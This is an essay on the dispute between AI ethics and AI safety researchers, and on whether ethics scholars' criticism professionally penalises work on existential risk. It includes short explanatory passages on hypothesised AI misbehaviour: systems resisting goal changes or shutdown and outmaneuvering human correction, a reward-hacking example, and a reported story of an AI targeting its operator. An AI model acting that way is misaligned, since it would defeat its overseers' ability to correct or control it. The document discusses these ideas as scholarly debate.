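# Criticism from AI ethics scholars as a professional cost of research on existential risk from AI

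## The two research communities, the three charges and what counts as a professional cost

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Academics who study it mostly work in or near AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control and aligned with human intentions. A neighbouring field, AI ethics, studies the social harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, surveillance, labour abuses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Prominent AI ethics scholars have criticised research on existential risk as a distraction from those harms, as advertising for the AI industry and as the product of a suspect ideology. Some researchers on existential risk say this criticism has imposed a professional cost on people who work on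 the subject. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether the critics are right, and in some ways a harder one, because referees and hiring committees seldom explain their decisions in public.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen to people once machines far surpassed them in intelligence. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated this philosophical worry as engineering problems. These included how to keep a system from doing damage while pursuing its goal, how to stop it from earning its reward by a trick (as when a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of removing it), and how people can supervise work they cannot check in full. Researchers now run experiments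 on trained models, attack them to find failures, reverse-engineer their internal computations and prove theorems about idealised agents.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers audit systems already in use, develop mathematical definitions of fairness, study the working conditions of people who label training data, and try to give the people a system affects a say in its design. Suppose a model that scores loan applications rejects too many people from one district. A safety researcher would probably ask whether the training objective matched what the bank wanted. An ethics researcher would ask who chose that objective, whose past disadvantage the data carry forward, and where applicants can appeal.

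The two fields also publish differently. AI ethics has two main conferences, both founded in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES, up to July 2025. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers. Much of the newest safety work comes out as preprints and blog posts. Safety researchers who want peer review will often face referees from outside their field, while ethics scholars who submit to FAccT mostly won't.

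Funding is harder to divide between the two communities. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, is a large source of funding for AI safety. Many of its adherents hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published a much-disputed open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But industry, philanthropy and governments all fund research on responsible AI, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how much any of these funders encourages hostility between the fields. Kasirzadeh, who has written on both sides of the divide, holds posts at Carnegie Mellon University and Google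 DeepMind and a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

### Why the labels fit badly

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that autumn, he said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis. Häggström, a mathematician who leans towards the safety side, also wants to stop calling the two sets of issues "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts now expect the decisive breakthroughs within years.

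The shorthand also fits ethics research poorly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in their guide *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023, revised September 2024) that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. They also object to the other labels. Longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" can't belong to one camp. And if "safety" means only safety from extinction, a discriminatory policing tool doesn't count as a safety problem, even for the people it singles out. Civil society groups made a similar point in Data & Society's letter *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), which asked the new US AI Safety Institute to include the whole range of algorithmic harms in its idea of safety. "Existential" is ambiguous too, because some ethics scholars apply it to threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

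Roytburg and Miller scored papers from twelve conferences by counting words typical of each field. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both. This measure is crude, because someone who writes about "robustness" and "fairness" in the same abstract has not necessarily joined both communities. The same study found that more than 80% of co-authorship links join people of the same kind. Still, the two communities are not closed to each other.

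Concern about existential risk is not confined to people who would call themselves safety researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Many people who work on reward hacking or robustness, meanwhile, never mention extinction. For the question of professional cost, the relevant criterion is whether a researcher's work is visibly about existential risk, whatever their department or label.

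### The three charges

The distraction charge is that attention, money and talent are limited, so devoting them to an uncertain future catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI already harms, many of them in groups with little power. Janet Haven, the head of the research institute Data & Society, made a moderate version of the charge in a statement to the US Senate, saying that doomsday is a possible risk but that policymaking should start from the problems Americans have today. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. On the constructive side, the executive committee of FAccT told policymakers, in a statement that more than 250 members of its community signed, that tools for building safer technology already exist and called on them to use these. The charge is still being made, for example by Lennard (2026), who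 complains in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

The hype charge is that talk of AI powerful enough to end humanity exaggerates what the products can do, and so helps the companies that sell them to attract investment and shape regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to bad findings by calling for more research. The AI companies, by this account, use future problems to distract from present ones. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics, accused executives of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent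 while lobbying to regulate themselves. The charge also involves academics, because some have lent their names to warnings of extinction. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signers of a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023, included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside the Toronto computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

The ideology charge is that concern about existential risk grew out of discredited or dangerous beliefs about humanity's future, including longtermism, and that these beliefs, more than evidence about AI, determine what their adherents treat as urgent. Critics cited in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* trace longtermism back to the eugenics movement. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the wider cluster of beliefs.

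Some of these charges could be right and others wrong. For example, companies could profit from talking about existential risk from AI even if the risk is real. The charges also reflect differently on a researcher. Someone who accepts the distraction charge may think the researcher is merely mistaken about priorities, while someone who accepts the hype charge may think the researcher is naive. The ideology charge is more personal because it casts doubt on the researcher's values, and it would probably do more damage in a job interview than in a referee's report.

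### What a professional cost would look like

A professional cost is a loss in publication, employment, collaboration or standing that a researcher suffers because of the topic they study. An insult on social media becomes such a cost only when colleagues, editors, students or employers act on it.

This criticism can directly affect peer review. Referees usually judge a paper's importance as well as its correctness, so a referee who believes that work on existential risk takes resources from people in need can find every step of the argument sound and still rate the paper as unimportant, or even harmful. If the other referees are lukewarm, one such judgement may be enough to get the paper rejected.

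The charges affect hiring less directly. Committee members who believe none of them may still expect trouble from a colleague who has called this research a front for the industry, from students who will object, or from a dean who would rather avoid the argument. A cautious committee with 200 applicants can avoid this trouble by choosing someone else, and it will probably never have to say why.

An existential risk researcher may lose a possible collaboration when an email goes unanswered. An ethics scholar might decline a joint paper because they disagree with it, or might like the project but worry about how it will look to friends at FAccT. Only the second kind of refusal counts as a professional cost here, and the researcher can rarely tell which kind they received.

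Campus reputation is the most public of these channels. Students may petition against a research centre or its donor, a campus newspaper may print an attack on a visiting speaker, and colleagues may then quietly keep their distance. Because these campaigns leave documents, they are easier to study than private committee discussions, but they may also look more common than they are.

Criticism is not in itself a penalty. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind arguments for existential risk from AI. It appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*, where researchers who hold those assumptions can reply. That is ordinary scholarly disagreement, and it would be even if the tone were much ruder. A useful test is whether the decision about a paper or candidate would have been the same for equally good work on an equally uncertain topic, such as the long-run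 effects of geoengineering. If so, the topic carried no penalty. The test does not settle every case, because a referee may sincerely judge existential risk to be a pseudo-problem, and then the scholarly verdict is also the penalty for the topic. Even then, one can ask whether the referee engaged with the paper's argument.

Open attack is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model classify some 3,500 papers by how they treat the other field, and checked 272 of its judgements themselves. Attempts to discredit the other side made up 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers, 32 papers in all. About 95% did not seriously engage with the dispute. If the criticism does harm researchers professionally, it is probably mostly through conversations, social media and confidential decisions, which a survey of papers would not capture. Bristow and colleagues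 note that some ethics scholars were also penalised for raising algorithmic harms, often by companies that now invest in work on future risks.

### Grading the evidence

The best evidence of a professional cost is a decision with stated reasons, such as a report in which a referee rejects a paper because of its topic or an email in which a committee member explains a vote. It records both the loss and the motive, although people sometimes write down a polite reason instead of the real one.

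A first-person report under the researcher's own name is weaker evidence. Others can check the dates and circumstances, and the researcher has risked some reputation by making the report, but an applicant who fails to get a job has to guess why.

Anonymous reports are weaker still, because nobody can check them or hear the other side. But a real penalty would give its victims good reason to stay anonymous, so such reports shouldn't be dismissed altogether. A typical example is in the earlier version of Bristow and colleagues' guide, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which quotes an unnamed person on a taboo under which you'll be "treated like a crazy person and it will affect your job prospects". The 2024 revision drops the quotation but keeps the general complaint of social and professional punishment. Both versions thank their helpers collectively and leave out some references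 because the topic is sensitive. This suggests that people on one side or both expected trouble, but it isn't evidence that anyone's career suffered.

A statistical pattern, by contrast, covers thousands of people, so a single grievance is unlikely to distort it, but it does not reveal motives. Roytburg and Miller write of a "high social and professional cost" of crossing between the fields, and recommend mixed review panels to lower it. But they measured who writes papers with whom, and the same pattern would appear if safety and ethics researchers worked in different departments on different questions and bore each other no ill will.

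There is also no grade of evidence that covers people who were deterred from the topic. A doctoral student who hears that it is career suicide and picks another one never receives a rejection, so they don't appear in any record.

Before attributing a particular setback to criticism from ethics scholars, one has to rule out more ordinary explanations. The work may look speculative. A paper on the odds of extinction this century makes claims about systems that nobody has built, and a referee can object to that without any view on whether the research is a distraction or ideological. The work may also lack data. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics scholars complain that safety researchers attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, which is a fair objection from a referee when it is accurate. The paper may fall outside a journal's scope. Ethics scholars face this obstacle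 too. Roytburg and Miller observe that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into something an engineer can build, and a machine learning conference may reject such a paper for that reason alone. Or the work may be weak, since selective conferences reject most submissions and authors are not the best judges of their own papers. The field's publishing habits can also hurt a job application, because a candidate whose best ideas are in blog posts has few refereed articles to show a hiring committee, whatever its members think of existential risk.

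Even a loss caused by the research topic may have nothing to do with AI ethics. A machine learning professor who regards all talk of extinction as science fiction can block a candidate without ever having read Gebru. Attributing a loss to the ethics scholars' criticism requires some sign of a connection, such as a referee who repeats one of the charges, a committee member who brings one up, or a petition that quotes one.

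## From 2013 to 2023, indifference turns into open dispute

### Polite indifference in machine learning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, began warning colleagues in 2013 about losing control of advanced AI, on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In April 2014 he made the same case to the public in an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later and gave the argument its best-known form. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the argument in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. The machine will probably have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing its goal, because these things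 help with almost any goal. A machine that could also improve its own design might surpass people in planning and persuasion, and they could then no longer correct a mistake in its goal.

Most machine learning researchers weren't interested in existential risk from AI. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had entered the field hoping to catch the rise of deep learning, remembers colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy". They discounted Russell too, because they associated him with the older approaches that machine learning had displaced. The three best-known figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all downplayed the danger. Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which implies that the problem could be real one day but that working on it now is a waste of time. Bengio soon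 took the milder view that a few people should probably think about the risk, but that there were more pressing problems.

By 2016 open mockery had become rarer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared that year, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would answer that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision. If he asked whether the prospect worried them, most said no. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and looking for a polite way to change the subject.

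Krueger is recalling these events about ten years later, and he has a stake in the argument. He describes no rejected paper or lost job, and he says many colleagues thought it fine to work on something so speculative, since that is what research is for. But his account helps with the question of who was responsible. Neither FAccT nor AIES existed before 2018, and the people who responded to Krueger with indifference worked on vision and graph networks. If a student dropped the subject in 2014 because professors thought it silly, the likely cause was machine learning researchers' own idea of what counted as serious work.

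### Crawford's argument from present injustice

By Krueger's account, some machine learning researchers were also starting to call talk of superintelligence a distraction, mainly because they thought such systems were too far off. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, called it a distraction from existing problems in her June 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while engineers were building sexism and racism into software that might already be deepening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator",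 but that AI already threatened people who faced bias.

Ng and Crawford would probably both have advised a doctoral student against studying existential risk, but for different reasons. Ng thought people who studied it were wasting their own time, while Crawford thought they were taking part in a debate that reflected the fears of a privileged group and drew money and concern away from people AI already harmed. Crawford's complaint is a moral one, and academics forgive a colleague's eccentric interests more readily than a colleague's part in an injustice. Her remark about affluent white men is more relevant to why this danger had attracted the money and the conferences, which was closer to her subject, than to whether the danger is real, since a warning may be correct whoever gives it.

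Four months later Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, put the argument to scientists in the journal *Nature* (Crawford and Calo 2016). They had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, and came away thinking that the field had no agreed method for measuring the lasting effects of autonomous systems on people, although hospitals and courts already relied on such systems. In Chicago, an algorithm picked out people who were likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study they cite, this made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. Another model, for predicting complications of pneumonia, recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though asthma made them especially vulnerable. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records used to train the model. Crawford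 and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which would examine the history and institutions around a system at every stage from conception to regulation, and asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in it.

Existential risk takes up little of the article. Crawford and Calo treat it as a thought experiment, like the trolley problem, and call thought experiments valuable but insufficient. They neither ask anyone to stop studying it nor show that it had taken money from other research. As evidence of distraction, they say that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate for a few years, but they don't measure this. They also mention a proposal for a "red button" that researchers could press if a system seemed to be getting out of control, and classify it as corporate compliance. The paper they cite for it, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, is an early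 piece of AI safety research. Apparently they did not consider some work on losing control of AI a distraction when it looked like ordinary engineering.

### Gebru's departure from Google

The disagreement became much more bitter after December 2020, when Gebru lost her job at Google. Margaret Mitchell, another computer scientist, had founded the Ethical AI team there and hired Gebru to lead it with her. Mitchell (2024) told the US Senate that executives had supported the team. But the team's basic idea, to think through foreseeable risks while developing a technology, proved hard to fit into the company's standard practices.

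The dispute began with a paper on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost of such a model before building it, and that they carefully choose and document its training text. It also encouraged research into approaches other than building ever larger models. Fortune (2020) reported that the paper drew attention to racial bias in these models, which Google was developing, and that the company asked Gebru to withdraw it from a conference. Gebru and Google agree that the company made this request but disagree about what happened next.

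Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had not met the company's bar for publication and that Gebru had responded by setting conditions for staying. He told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. Gebru acknowledged setting conditions and saying she would "work on a last date" if Google refused them, but she denied having resigned. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that the team had started using the word "resignated". In Gebru's account, reported by The Next Web, Google sacked her over an email in which she told colleagues that the company was silencing marginalised voices. She said her managers called the email "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment at once.

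Whichever version is right, Gebru lost her job over a dispute about whether she could publish a paper, and senior people gave their reasons in writing. This is much stronger evidence of a professional cost than most complaints in this quarrel offer. Many in the field took Gebru's side. The following week she took part in workshops at NeurIPS, the largest annual AI research conference, and she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the support there had been "therapeutic". In January 2021 Google suspended Mitchell's access to its systems. The Alphabet Workers Union, in its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), called the suspension and Gebru's firing an attack on the people trying to make Google's technology more ethical. Google dismissed Mitchell the next month.

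Ethics scholars could easily conclude that Google had paid for research on the harms of AI only until the research criticised a kind of system that the company wanted to build. When AI companies later began to speak of safety, a skeptic could say that they preferred to worry about machines that didn't exist yet because such worries required no change to the products they were selling. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, mainly so that he could criticise it freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. Reporters around the world covered his fears about future AI, and the contrast with 2020 was hard to miss.

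The affair, though, is evidence against Google's managers. Neither side's account involves academics who study existential risk. Many of those academics also came to share the concern raised in the paper about building ever larger models, and they said so publicly in March 2023.

### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for a government moratorium if they could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with oversight from outside auditors. The institute also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks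 to identify synthetic media, a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for technical safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that it was not calling for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

Less of the letter is about extinction than the reaction might suggest. The institute first asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away fulfilling jobs, and then asked about nonhuman minds that might replace us. *Stochastic Parrots* comes first in the letter's list of supporting research because the list is alphabetical, but the institute included the paper deliberately, and doing so did not have the intended effect.

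Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, replied on 31 March, about a week after the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, and noted that they had made similar ones in 2021. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes them calling longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems in use. Axbom (2023) quotes their dismay at the number of computing professionals who had signed the letter.

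They wanted regulation that would force companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to answer for their products' output. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary that Gebru's new research institute published, adds the prevention of exploitative labour practices. They did not ask for a pause. They objected to describing AI development as a race in which society can choose only the speed, because they saw it as a series of decisions that companies make for profit.

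Both lists of demands included labels on synthetic media, corporate responsibility for harm, and much stronger regulation, and a legislator could have adopted most of both. The two sides disagreed about the source of the danger. The institute was worried about powerful systems that even their makers could not understand or control. Gebru and her co-authors blamed the makers, and argued that talk of uncontrollable digital minds helped these companies by making their products sound more powerful than they were.

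The objections Reuters collected were more varied. Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, a fair question, since the proposal depended on that phrase. She also said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whom the institute had also cited, objected that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen the danger from nuclear war or climate change. Her position shows how poorly the division into two camps describes the people in them. Her cited paper, written with Benjamin Bucknall, has "existential risk factor" in its title, and AIES, an ethics conference, accepted it in 2022.

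Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserve serious attention, and that citing researchers only claimed their support for the sentence the citation was attached to. Citations normally work this way in a journal article, but the defense is less convincing for an open letter, where readers may well take a list of experts for a list of supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and that the institute then began to verify new ones. The same article puts the Musk Foundation's 2021 gift to the institute at about 3.5 million euros. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, but Musk's money and signature made it easier for critics to present the campaign as a rich man's project.

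The older objection from within machine learning also persisted. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng called the proposed pause ill-advised and complained that AI "doomsayers" had done a much better job than optimists of shaping the story. The signers therefore faced some critics who thought they exaggerated the technology's dangers and underrated its benefits, and others who thought they were advertising it. An academic who lost a colleague's respect that spring could have lost it for either reason.

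### One sentence about extinction

More replies followed in May, several of them prompted by Hinton's resignation. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning about the present risks of AI for years (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023). A group of 16 women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South, criticised the press for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers. In a letter that Free Press published and announced in *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), they asked journalists and policymakers to seek guidance from the communities that AI harms most. They also wrote that the present risk is "existential" for a refugee who loses the right to asylum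 because of racism in border management.

At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the danger of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", along with other large threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no pause, regulator or law, so people who disagreed about these could sign it. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts shared these concerns. With common knowledge, each expert knows that the others are worried and that the others know this too, so someone who has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish has less to lose by speaking.

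The preamble is therefore indirect evidence that people working on the subject felt some pressure to stay silent. It doesn't show who applied the pressure, and the dismissiveness that Krueger remembers from machine learning would explain it at least as well as anything ethics scholars had written. The list of signers did much to counter that dismissiveness. After May 2023, nobody could easily tell a student that no serious computer scientist worried about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio first, two of the three people whose indifference had carried so much weight ten years before. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 professors of AI among the signers.

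The same list made matters worse with the other critics because it included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anyone who already suspected that talk of extinction served the industry could now point to their names. The press release called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the one-sentence statement, which newspapers could print in full, mentions none of them.

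Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded the next day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked why anyone would single out extinction when a pandemic was still under way, war in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which the statement omits, had very likely begun. They argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and instead call for their elimination.

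This argument has some force against the executives, who were warning of extinction while building the technology that might cause it. It has less force against the academics, because the statement gives no date, and a person can think a danger deserves a large effort now without expecting it to arrive with the next product. Governments prepare for pandemics on the same reasoning. The comparison with more urgent problems is harder to dismiss, because calling something a priority means ranking it above other things, and the signers had not said what should rank lower.

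### *Nature* takes a side

In June 2023 *Nature*, which had published Crawford and Calo on the subject in 2016, ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues summarise its two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings AI companies investment, weakens the case for regulating them and increases the danger from new military technology. The second is that such talk allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion and shut other people out. The editors compared the talk of future dangers to a magician's sleight of hand, called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering", and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them.

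Two historians of a sort responded within weeks, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly.

In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) called the *Nature* editorial "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged the journal to reconsider. Both had an interest in the matter, since Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price had been its academic director. They argued from past disasters, though only Connelly holds a chair in history. They also found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and noted that another Cambridge centre had tried to cover near and distant risks together since 2016.

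Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might endanger the whole species, Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the chance of a serious accident is about 1 in 10 million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof, and he thinks *Nature* could not possibly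 have had the expertise to meet it.

Price anticipates the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe. He answers that experts' probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Many ethics scholars reject those estimates as guesswork, although Price is right that people often have to make decisions with nothing better. His principle shows that nobody should ignore the risk, but it doesn't address the editorial's concerns about how much attention the risk should get and whether the way people talk about it helps the companies.

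The editorial mattered to researchers on existential risk because it appeared in *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals in science. They might reasonably wonder how a paper on the subject would fare there after the journal's editors had called such concerns fearmongering. But the editorial doesn't show that *Nature* rejected any paper because of its topic, and the journal also printed a letter from Price and Connelly in reply.

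### A catalogue of grievances

By the end of 2023, Thorin Bristow and Luke Thorburn had compiled the complaints that the two sides had accumulated about each other in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*. They argued against the division into camps and advised readers in a hurry to skip the part that describes it, but that part is a useful record of the dispute.

Ethics scholars complained that safety advocates had called their concerns dumb, or mere arguments about status, and that some had gloated over press attention to their own ideas. The ethics scholars also saw the safety side as a well-organised rival that was better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions, though some on the safety side deny this imbalance. Critics also faulted the quality of the science, saying that safety advocates had failed to explain how AI would kill everyone, drawn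 faulty analogies with nuclear weapons, and fabricated a story about an AI that tried to eliminate its operator.

Safety researchers complained that their critics dismissed uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. To them, working only on present harms looked like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They resented critics for calling their concerns a fetish, a pseudo-religion and "criti-hype", which is criticism that repeats a company's own boasts about its product, and for calling large language models "spicy autocorrect". They also objected to accusations of racism and eugenics, and said that people who raised their concerns in good faith suffered socially and professionally.

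Bristow and Thorburn support each complaint with a few references, many of them to blog posts, social media and newspaper articles. They did not survey anyone, so their catalogue shows that somebody made each complaint but not how many people shared it. They cite one newspaper article for the claim of professional punishment on the safety side and one magazine article for the claim that companies fired ethics researchers. The public record of what happened at Google provides much more evidence for the second claim.

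They also relay anecdotes about safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people there why they dismissed the risk of AI escaping control. Such direct questioning may be normal among safety researchers, but the ethics scholars felt interrogated and came away uncomfortable and distrustful. The anecdotes are second-hand and include no names, dates or places. If the anecdotes are accurate, some safety researchers damaged their standing with ethics scholars by the way they argued, and they might have done so on any topic.

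The September 2024 revision, which added the philosopher Diana Acosta-Navas as a third author, omits the anecdote. Bristow and colleagues instead write that the communities have different norms, have often had little real contact and can talk past one another. They don't explain the change, which could reflect doubts about the story or just a wish to ease tensions. The revision also uses softer wording elsewhere, saying that companies "professionally penalized" ethics researchers where the first version said they "fired" them. But it adds that ethics scholars see the safety community as a closed group, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent and secular backgrounds, who overlook problems that people like them seldom face. Crawford had made much the same point in 2016.

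Bristow and his two co-authors withhold six references in the first version and seven in the revision. They say this protects individuals and keeps attention on the conflict as a whole instead of on single incidents, and they offer to supply the references to readers who need them. Some of the omissions are unsurprising, such as the source for the insult "dumb" and the sources for people who reject any attempt at reconciliation. The three also encourage readers to say so publicly when they agree with the other side, and they give the example of ethics scholars acknowledging that not all recent AI hype is snake oil. More surprisingly, they withhold the reference for this example in the revision, although they cite many other people's social media posts by name.

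## From 2023 to 2024, existential-risk research is accused of a suspect ideology

By the end of 2023, when Bristow and Thorburn listed accusations of racism and eugenics among the safety side's grievances, Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru had developed those accusations into a theory. Torres had spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In January 2023, Torres opened Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series about longtermism and scientific racism, with an essay on an old email by Nick Bostrom. Torres was also writing a paper with Gebru about the beliefs behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. At a public Truthdig event that July, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym TESCREAL arose because many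 people in the race belonged to several movements at once, and listing the movements every time became unmanageable. The paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, came out in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

Gebru and Torres argue that seven movements form a single bundle descended from eugenics. They also argue that its members still hold discriminatory attitudes and that talk of safety helps them escape responsibility for harm. They end by asking engineers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

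### Seven movements and a common ancestor

Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and greater abilities. The Extropians, who organised in 1988, were a libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to change the world beyond recognition, and Cosmists hope that our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, who gathered around the blog LessWrong, try to rid their thinking of bias. The last two terms in the acronym are effective altruism and longtermism.

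The evidence that these movements form one bundle is mostly that they overlap. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, lists Bostrom under four of the seven movements and Eliezer Yudkowsky under three. The movements share donors, a story in which AGI leads either to paradise or to extinction, and, as Gebru said at the event, conferences. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money, and histories of eugenics. Such material can show what the leaders believe and whom they fund, but finding out how many AI safety researchers share those beliefs would take a survey.

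Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. (For a while Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList", as Truthdig noted.) But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

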